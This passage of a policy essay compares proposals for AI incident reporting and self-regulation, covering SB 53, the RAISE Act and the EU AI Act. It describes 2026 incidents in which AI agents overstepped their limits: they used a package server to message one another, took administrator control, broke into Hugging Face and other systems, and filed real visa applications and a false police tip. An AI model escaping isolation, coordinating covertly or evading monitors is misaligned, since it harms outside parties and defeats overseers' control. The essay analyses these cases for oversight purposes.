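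Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April, arguing that competition keeps developers from being careful. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while its competitors raced ahead. If every developer had to follow the same rules, none would lose business by following them.

In June, Google published a plan for a FINRA-style body called a FARO. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models, and the White House pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. This unpredictability gave developers a reason to want a formal regulator.

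On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an industry-funded Frontier AI Standards Body supervised by the federal government. Under Google's version, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, it would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

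The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the idea, much as Covino had predicted. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

The White House was already considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The regulator would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and the president's chief of staff was reviewing it. Officials later circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's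 *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law later. For now it has no legal force, so it is closer to the voluntary rules NERC wrote before the 2005 law than to the binding rules of NERC or FINRA today.

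Congress may take a different route. A draft Senate bill would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Long-Term Stock Exchange has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards that would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' safeguards (Traders Magazine, *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, 2026). Companies choose where to list their shares, so a developer that disliked these rules could presumably list elsewhere. In early December a FINRA for AI was still a proposal.

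### Objections to a FINRA for AI

The Council on Foreign Relations authors, two of whom used to advise federal agencies on AI, think the FINRA model could work but that its supporters have left the hard questions open, including how to fund it. They would use only money from outside the AI industry to define what counts as safe, because before the 2008 financial crisis bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. Industry money could still pay for shared testing equipment.

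They also say that an AI body could not simply borrow something like NERC's megawatt thresholds, because there is no settled science for measuring how dangerous a model is. They worry about secrecy and access as well. FINRA's inspections do not uncover national security secrets, but tests of frontier models will, and a body with early access to every developer's models would be an obvious target for spies. Each developer now decides what outside testers may see, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. The grid does not have this access problem with its largest events, because other companies' instruments record them.

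The safeguards in finance may also be weakening. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, and Thomas relies on a similar majority to prevent capture. But Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, which would undo a reform that followed a 1996 enforcement action against its predecessor. NERC has a stricter rule, which bars its board members from having financial ties to the companies it regulates. Industry influences NERC mainly by voting on its standards, whereas FINRA's rules do not have to pass an industry ballot.

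The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects government, rather than industry, to end up controlling self-regulation. In the 1930s the chairman of the SEC said that the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulation had left gaps, and the agency has gradually taken more control of the rules. Courts have also favored closer supervision. Congress cannot give a private body coercive power without government supervision, and a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. But closer supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

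A NERC-style body might avoid the worst of this problem. NERC can fine a grid company but issues no licence that it could revoke, and FERC sees each penalty before it takes effect. But an AI body that could block a model's release would have a power much closer to expulsion.

Cato's alternative is a network of small private evaluators, each supervised by the agency that already has expertise in the subject, such as the health department for biological risks. Cato would have a federal agency either make any decision that compels disclosure or promptly review it before it takes effect. Mandatory incident reporting compels disclosure, so on this view a private body could help design the reports but should not make the final decision on who must file them.

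The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, wants more public control. Wilkins (2026) argues in *Fear Itself* for democratic oversight of AI, with a say for workers and civil society. Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* that a self-regulatory organisation could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense.

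Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA enforces nearly a century of federal securities law as well as its own rules. This objection applies even more strongly to a copy of NERC, because Section 215 sets no technical requirements. If NERC's standards omit a danger, as the 2003 rules omitted trees, companies are usually free to ignore it. Reporting is an exception, since the Department of Energy requires its own disturbance form alongside NERC's rules. Congress would need to add a similar requirement to give a NERC for AI the same backstop.

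### Who can change a reporting threshold

The two federal agencies have different powers over the industry bodies they supervise:

| Power | FERC over NERC | SEC over FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Approving rules | Must approve every standard before it takes effect | Must approve major changes; can reverse minor ones within 60 days |
| Getting a rule on a new subject | Can order NERC to write one | Can write its own |
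| Changing the wording | Cannot; must send the standard back | Can add to, delete from or abolish a rule |
| Punishing companies directly | Yes | Yes |

Thomas argues that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC responds badly to an order. That slightly overstates FERC's weakness, because section 215 lets it take action against NERC for disobeying. But FERC still cannot write the missing text itself.

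The power to change the wording matters most for reporting thresholds. FERC left the industry to define an attempted cyber attack, and NERC was still recruiting people to fix the definition in 2025. An agency with the SEC's powers could have added a sentence to the standard, though it might not have, since the SEC rarely edits the rules of the bodies it supervises. FERC could also have ordered NERC to fix the definition by a set date, as it did for the data centre standards in 2026.

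The solar threshold offers a better comparison, because two regulators dealt with the same problem. The Department of Energy, which controls its own form, added a criterion for solar losses while NERC was still drafting, but that criterion would probably miss a brief loss spread across many solar farms. NERC's version, written by the industry's engineers, is the better rule because it counts those losses, but it will probably not bind companies until 2028.

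Thomas's design for AI would combine the two approaches. The supervising agency could demand a rule by a legal deadline and impose its own if the industry body's response was inadequate. This would let the agency set a rough reporting threshold within months and replace it when the developers' experts produced a better one. The design may also be legally safer than giving the agency only FERC's more limited powers, since some courts have suggested that the government must be able to edit a private regulator's rules.

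Thomas would also give the industry no say over the threshold that decides which developers must join. He suggests starting with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Established companies would have an interest in setting the threshold to suit themselves, because it decides who bears the costs and who votes. The same conflict arises with incident reports, because developers would vote on how many of their own failures outsiders hear about. Cato, which opposes a single FINRA for AI, also wants a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to decide which models are capable enough to be covered by the rules.

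An agency with the power to rewrite standards could also weaken them, for example by raising a reporting threshold until developers had almost nothing to report. FERC cannot do this on its own because it cannot rewrite a standard. Thomas would require public comment, stated reasons and court review for the agency's changes. A law could go further and let the agency lower a reporting threshold quickly but make it complete all those steps before raising one.

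## AI reporting laws and the incidents that tested them

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union wrote their reporting rules for AI developers before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Grid regulators can draw on decades of blackouts when they set a reporting threshold in megawatts, but the legislators had no comparable record of AI incidents. Most of the triggers they chose describe disasters, and the incidents of 2026 were much smaller.

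### California's four triggers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and death or injury results.
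- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke the behaviour.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from certain causes, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

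Only the fourth trigger can cover a near miss. A grid rule modeled on the other three would require reporting a blackout only if it had hurt someone or done enormous damage.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. The report is short, like the grid's form. It includes the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain-language description and whether the event involved a model the company was using internally. Members of the public can also file reports.

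New York's RAISE Act was originally broader than California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered events such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The break-in at Hugging Face would arguably have been reportable under the June version.

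The amended act shortens the deadline to 72 hours, and an Illinois law, SB 315, sets the same deadline. Both take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both laws use essentially the same definition as California and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

### The European duty

The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. Its reporting duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty is to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

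The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out what makes an incident serious. It must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about the confusion.

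A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". The first report is due within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The deadline is longer for a death than for a cybersecurity breach, probably because an attacker or a runaway system can strike again within days. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

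| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | **Not yet in force**; starts at the beginning of 2027 | In force since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | One of the four events above | Essentially the same as California | One of the four harms above; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
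| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the police or another public safety agency for imminent risks | DIGIT, a new state office | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the state office | None required; reports are confidential |
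| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million in California. California's maximum is also less than the $1.58 million a day that a grid company can be fined for a single violation.

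California's first yearly summary of incident reports is due from January 2027. If no developer has reported an incident that meets the definition, the summary will show zero incidents, as NERC's cyber incident count did for 2015 and 2016.

### One breach under two laws

The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed it, published a technical report and let METR, which evaluates AI models, investigate.

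California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The first three triggers clearly did not apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is less clear. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking, so the exception for evaluations that provoke deception might not have covered it. But the state would still have had to conclude that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The officials' answer is defensible, though someone who read "materially" more loosely might have disagreed.

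OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably did not cover this one, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

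The worry about future incidents is sound on either reading, because the legal definition depends on harm and breaches vary in how much harm they do. An agent that damages a company's servers has probably caused serious harm to property. One that copies only a few files may not have, and one that escapes its test environment without touching anyone's systems certainly has not. Yet the same weakness in the developer's controls may cause all three. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a failed internal test, at least until the model reaches someone else's computers.

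GovAI adds that even when an incident is reportable, the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons with one another. METR was able to investigate the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI allowed it, and GovAI thinks the investigation's limited scope left important questions unanswered.

### Incidents that came to light late

Several other incidents became known during the autumn, and in most of them the delay in reporting was as troubling as the event. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.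 Separating notification from event analysis is meant to prevent this mistake.

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked it for comment.

Anthropic disclosed its own cases in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but used the real one. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic notified the department on 8 October and published a report the next day. The report did not name the affected systems, and a State Department official supplied the details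 about the visas, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and they complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. A deadline that starts at discovery, such as California's 15 days or the grid's 24 hours, would have covered only the time after Anthropic detected the tip.

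The false tip could have sent officers to someone's door, and the visa applications could have wasted consular staff's time, but neither caused the harm that California's first three triggers require. Based on the public facts, neither seems likely to meet the European definition either. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves, and takes this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting rules.

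The public record is probably also incomplete. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. On the grid, comparing reports with a second set of records revealed the missing ones, but the AI developers found these incidents by searching their own past activity, which an outsider cannot do.

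### The federal demand

The United States has no general federal duty to report such events, but Merken and Scarcella describe laws that cover some of them. For example, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. But a break-in at another company may matter little to the developer's own investors, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. The main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to provide when no person directed the agent to break in.

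On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and remedy the harm at once. President Trump had set up the task force shortly before, and "super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI. Aydogan, citing Axios, writes that the statement described these steps as a national security obligation rather than voluntary, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

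The demand had little legal basis. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders still warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Developers had reason to take the warning seriously after the export controls on Anthropic in June. But a company cannot learn from such a threat which events to report or what will happen if it fails to report one.

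The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. One of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, will design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The administration might also let the industry set up its own regulator for safety standards, according to Daws (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

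### The voluntary practices

A day after that meeting, three federal agencies published a more detailed scheme, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies were NIST, the government's standards institute; the NSA, an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity; and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The scheme lists ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

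The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event counts even if it affects no one outside the company, so the visa applications seem to qualify, as Hoefer observes. A near miss falls short of this but presents "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it.

This definition is much broader than the state laws' and better for learning, because it depends on what the agent did and not on how lucky the company was afterwards. Hoefer adds that the practices include preserving evidence, keeping tamper-proof logs, analysing root causes and strengthening controls before restarting the system. Together with the channels for notifying the three agencies, these steps cover both notification and event analysis.

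The word "uninstructed" in the definition would cause trouble in a binding rule. It excludes actions that an attacker has prompted, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads, and a developer may need days of searching through logs to find out whether that happened. NERC's drafters had a similar problem with sabotage and solved it by requiring reports of suspected intentional damage. An AI rule could likewise require a report whenever an agent exceeds its limits and let the developer determine the cause later.

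The practices also ask each company to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses. The same discretion is one reason grid companies filed so few cyber reports. The agencies list severity scores among their areas for future work, so a common scale may follow.

### Incentives and auditors

In November the government's AI task force discussed standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. A 2015 federal law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was close to expiring.

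Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, claims that the task force advised agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents. The two accounts differ over whether the operators who suffer attacks or the developers whose models cause incidents would benefit. The difference matters because protecting a hospital that reports an attack is much less controversial than protecting the company whose model caused it. A developer would be unwise to rely on such a policy until an agency publishes it.

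It is also unclear who will read the reports. NIST contributed to the practices through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which tests advanced models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A developer might describe a mistake more openly to technical staff than to officials who are also deciding whether to restrict its products.

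The companies that signed the White House accord have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor with access to a company's logs could check whether its reports are complete, as FERC's auditors did when they found unreported malware. Unlike FERC's auditors, who work for the regulator, these auditors will work for the companies they inspect.

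### Proposals for broader reporting

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, and the incidents of 2026 illustrate most of them:

| GovAI's recommendation | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Nearly all the current triggers require serious harm |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face, Gemini and visa incidents all happened in tests |
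| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | METR's inquiry depended on OpenAI's consent |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Outside researchers could only allege that some incidents involved OpenAI-linked agents |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators cannot reconstruct an event without the logs |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | A frank report can become evidence against the company |
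| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU does not require developers to share lessons |

GovAI's recommendations for independent investigations and a safe harbour conflict. An independent investigator will often find that the company made a mistake, and publishing that finding gives courts and regulators much of the information the safe harbour was meant to keep from them. GovAI may avoid some of this conflict by reserving investigations for more serious events and only piloting the safe harbour. Companies could then report smaller events through a protected channel, while larger events would receive closer scrutiny whatever the company had reported.

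The recommendation on tracing agents has no close parallel on the grid, where everyone knows who owns a failed line. A company that finds an intruder in its systems may be unable to tell which developer's model was responsible, or even whether the intruder was an AI. Better tracing would let victims report incidents that the developer missed or kept quiet about.

Other proposals would change who must report. Matias and Zhang object to defining the covered models by the amount of computation used to train them, because an agent's risk depends more on its autonomy, its tools and the setting where it works. They cite a University of Toronto study showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm. Developers cannot monitor a model once other people have downloaded it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the supply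 chain to companies that adapt and deploy models. This would close a gap, but it would also expand the duty from a handful of large developers to thousands of firms, most of which have no staff for it.

One bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. In a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a group of campaign organisations asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

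The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives more cautious advice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), its report on how California should carry out SB 53, describes the law as a way of producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose how those practices work, and the government checks their claims. The report recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, build up independent testing and assessment of models, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

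The Carnegie report also treats how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. Sorting matters under SB 53 partly because the public can file reports, so the emergency office could receive very few from developers and a great many from people who have had an unpleasant conversation with a chatbot. One of the report's writers has since joined that office and another has joined Anthropic, which gives them useful knowledge as well as an interest in the outcome.

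### The case for narrow triggers

Supporters of a narrow rule can cite the same uncertainty. The Carnegie report warns that responding too early to fast-changing technology may entrench policies that do not work. A law that requires reports only of deaths, injuries and huge losses is at least clear about most of what it covers, and legislators can extend it once they have seen what goes wrong. The incidents of summer 2026 weaken this argument, because the narrow rules brought in little of the evidence needed to revise them.

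A more serious objection is that an important report might go unread among thousands of unimportant ones. Under the federal practices, developers should expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If that is right, near misses will be common. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one in 100,000 ends in an event that fits the definition of a near miss. The developer would have to report ten a day, or about 3,650 a year. An emergency office with a few AI specialists could not read them all properly.

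Grid companies made the same prediction about cyber reports, but the rule they got never tested it. AI developers may have more to report, because they deliberately test whether their models will misbehave. That is mainly a reason not to require a separate urgent report to the government for every near miss. A rule could instead require prompt notice when an agent reaches systems outside the company, and a monthly count with a few worked examples for everything else.

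Wei and Heim found both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels in the industries they studied, which suggests that AI incident reporting could be divided between the two. AI already has a voluntary channel. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, describes an agreement under which leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The institute found that the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers share near misses through it.

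The objection that reporting is burdensome is easier to answer. The developers with the most capable models have large revenues, and they would need to record and investigate serious failures anyway. A form like California's requires a few facts. The burden grows if developers must report causes too early, or if four jurisdictions require the same facts on different forms and deadlines. A developer that had a qualifying incident in 2027 might have to notify New York and Illinois within 72 hours, California within 15 days and the EU by a deadline between those two. The grid's shared form for two federal reporting duties shows that regulators can reduce this duplication.

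Secrecy matters because an incident report may describe a weakness that other people could exploit. A report on how an agent escaped its limits would interest anyone who wanted to make another agent do the same, and each agency with a copy is another place it could be stolen from. California and the EU already keep individual reports confidential. A broader reporting trigger would put more sensitive material in government hands, but developers could leave the technical details out of the first notification and show them to investigators later under tighter control. However, confidentiality can also keep other developers from seeing details they may need to find the same weakness in their own systems.

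Liability is the strongest objection to broader reporting rules. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Under a narrow rule, a company writes such a report only after a disaster, when it would probably face lawsuits anyway. A near-miss rule would also require reports on events that might never have led to a lawsuit. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and propose cheaper reporting and strong standards on conflicts of interest.

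Safe harbours are the usual way to limit the legal risk of reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would shield developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also suggested a kind of bond that developers pay up front and get back in stages if they take part in good faith.

Giving developers that report an incident immunity for the incident itself would leave a victim such as Hugging Face to bear the loss, and might make developers less careful. A narrower rule could stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but still let them bring a case without it. Hugging Face could still sue using its own server logs, and a regulator could still punish a developer that hid an incident or filed a false account of it.

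## Applying the grid's process to an AI incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times before that. Under a process like the grid's, each of those occasions would have led to a report. The scheme below illustrates how NERC's steps could apply to the breach. No regulator has adopted it, and a rule designed around this breach may work poorly for the next incident.

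According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym. Most were meant to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software from a package server that OpenAI ran. Agents learned to leave notes for one another on that server, and later to reach the internet through it.

### What would trigger a report

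A developer would have to report once anyone on its staff found or suspected that one of these had happened:

- An agent reached a network, account or computer that its operator had not approved.
- An agent obtained a password, key or administrator rights that nobody had given it.
- Agents meant to work separately exchanged messages or files.
- Staff could not monitor or stop a running agent for 30 minutes.
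- A copy of a model's weights left approved storage.
- The developer stopped a run or shut down a system to contain an agent.

Reporting does not require anyone to judge what the agent intended or whether it hurt anyone. The 30-minute limit comes from the grid's rule for control centres. The requirement to report a shutdown is based on the grid's rule on deliberate load shedding, since a company that takes drastic action has usually recognised a serious problem. Developers would report only monthly totals for attempts that their controls blocked.

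US nuclear plants already report failures of this kind. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a utility that notified its regulator in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown.

Ortega would instead define an AI incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case", a structured argument, written before the model's release, that the model does not pose certain extreme risks. The developer would have 24 hours to report such an event. Ortega objects that the OECD's broader wording, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, gives an incident team no procedure to follow. If an agent seems to be helping someone attack a water plant, nobody on call may know enough about water plants to judge what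 is plausible. With a written case, the developer has done much of that thinking beforehand.

Ortega admits that developers would want to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the government review each case. Some grid companies defined attempted cyber attacks so narrowly that they never reported one. The proposal also covers only publicly available models, so it would have missed the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. A fixed list is cruder, but developers cannot narrow it. Ortega's test would work better as a supplement, to catch failures that nobody thought to list.

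### When the clock starts

Suppose the deadline is the grid's, which is 24 hours after recognition or the end of the next business day, whichever is later. The dates in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* would have produced four notices:

| What OpenAI found | Notice due | Timing relative to the break-in on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Next business day | About six weeks before |
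| Saturday 27 June: an alert led responders to agents using the package server as a message board and a route into the network | Monday 29 June | 12 days before |
| Sunday 5 July: someone had taken administrator-level control of the server | Monday 6 July | 5 days before |
| Sunday 19 July: an alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Monday 20 July | 9 days after |

The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it twice. If the reporting clock started only when senior staff understood what was happening, the first notice would not have been due until after the break-in. The clock therefore has to start when any employee recognises an event on the list, even if nobody yet thinks it matters.

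That would change how developers handle internal reports. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab where staff report worrying model behaviour on an internal chat platform, and others weigh several factors to decide how closely to investigate. Under this rule, a chat message could start a legal deadline, so someone would have to check each message against the list.

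A reporting deadline that starts when the developer recognizes an event also doesn't cover events that nobody notices. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A developer with worse monitoring would have had a later deadline, so the scheme would need a minimum standard for monitoring.

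### The first notice

The notice would fit on one page. This is roughly what OpenAI could have filed on 29 June:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| When staff recognised the event | 27 June |
| Trigger | Agents meant to work separately exchanged messages |
| Model | Under test, with safeguards reduced |
| Did agents reach systems outside the company? | Unknown |
| Has the activity stopped? | No; responders advised that the test could continue |
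| Outside parties notified | None |
| Contact | Name and phone number |

From this, a regulator would have learned that agents had got round their isolation from one another and that the test was still running. The obvious next step would have been to call and ask whether the agents could reach the internet. A second notice on 6 July would have reported that the same server was now compromised at administrator level. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests the next day, so the regulator would have had reason to ask what had changed.

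Earlier notice might not have prevented the break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew more than any regulator would have, and they still let the test run. A regulator might also have filed the notice and done nothing. Even so, somebody outside the company would have seen the June and July events together, which the leaders handling the July incident had not.

The form does not require a cause or a count of the agents involved, and the early count in this incident was far too low. People had believed that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face directly, but METR investigators found that about 700 had done so over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI also revised its public account several times. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, sees nothing wrong with that if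 the company dates each correction, and the same should apply to notices.

### A five-step severity scale

NERC can rank most events by megawatts. AI researchers have mostly ranked incidents by harm, which has no single unit. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and distinguishes ten types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a similar scale but does not claim that a given score means the same thing for every type of harm.

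Harm scales also put most incidents near the bottom. In the scale used by *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, level 5 for physical harm means more than a million deaths. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rated 96% of a set of self-driving vehicle incidents negligible or minor, so weighting them by severity added little information.

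An alternative is to grade what the agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) scores the worst action in an agent's log from 0 to 6, based on whether the agent used extra privileges, acted outside its scope or did something irreversible. This scoring showed that a defence that blocked every attack by the usual measure had still let an agent act outside its scope.

The illustrative scale also grades actions, since existing laws already cover deaths and enormous losses. An event gets the highest level whose condition it meets:

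| Level | Condition | Stage of the breach | What follows the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
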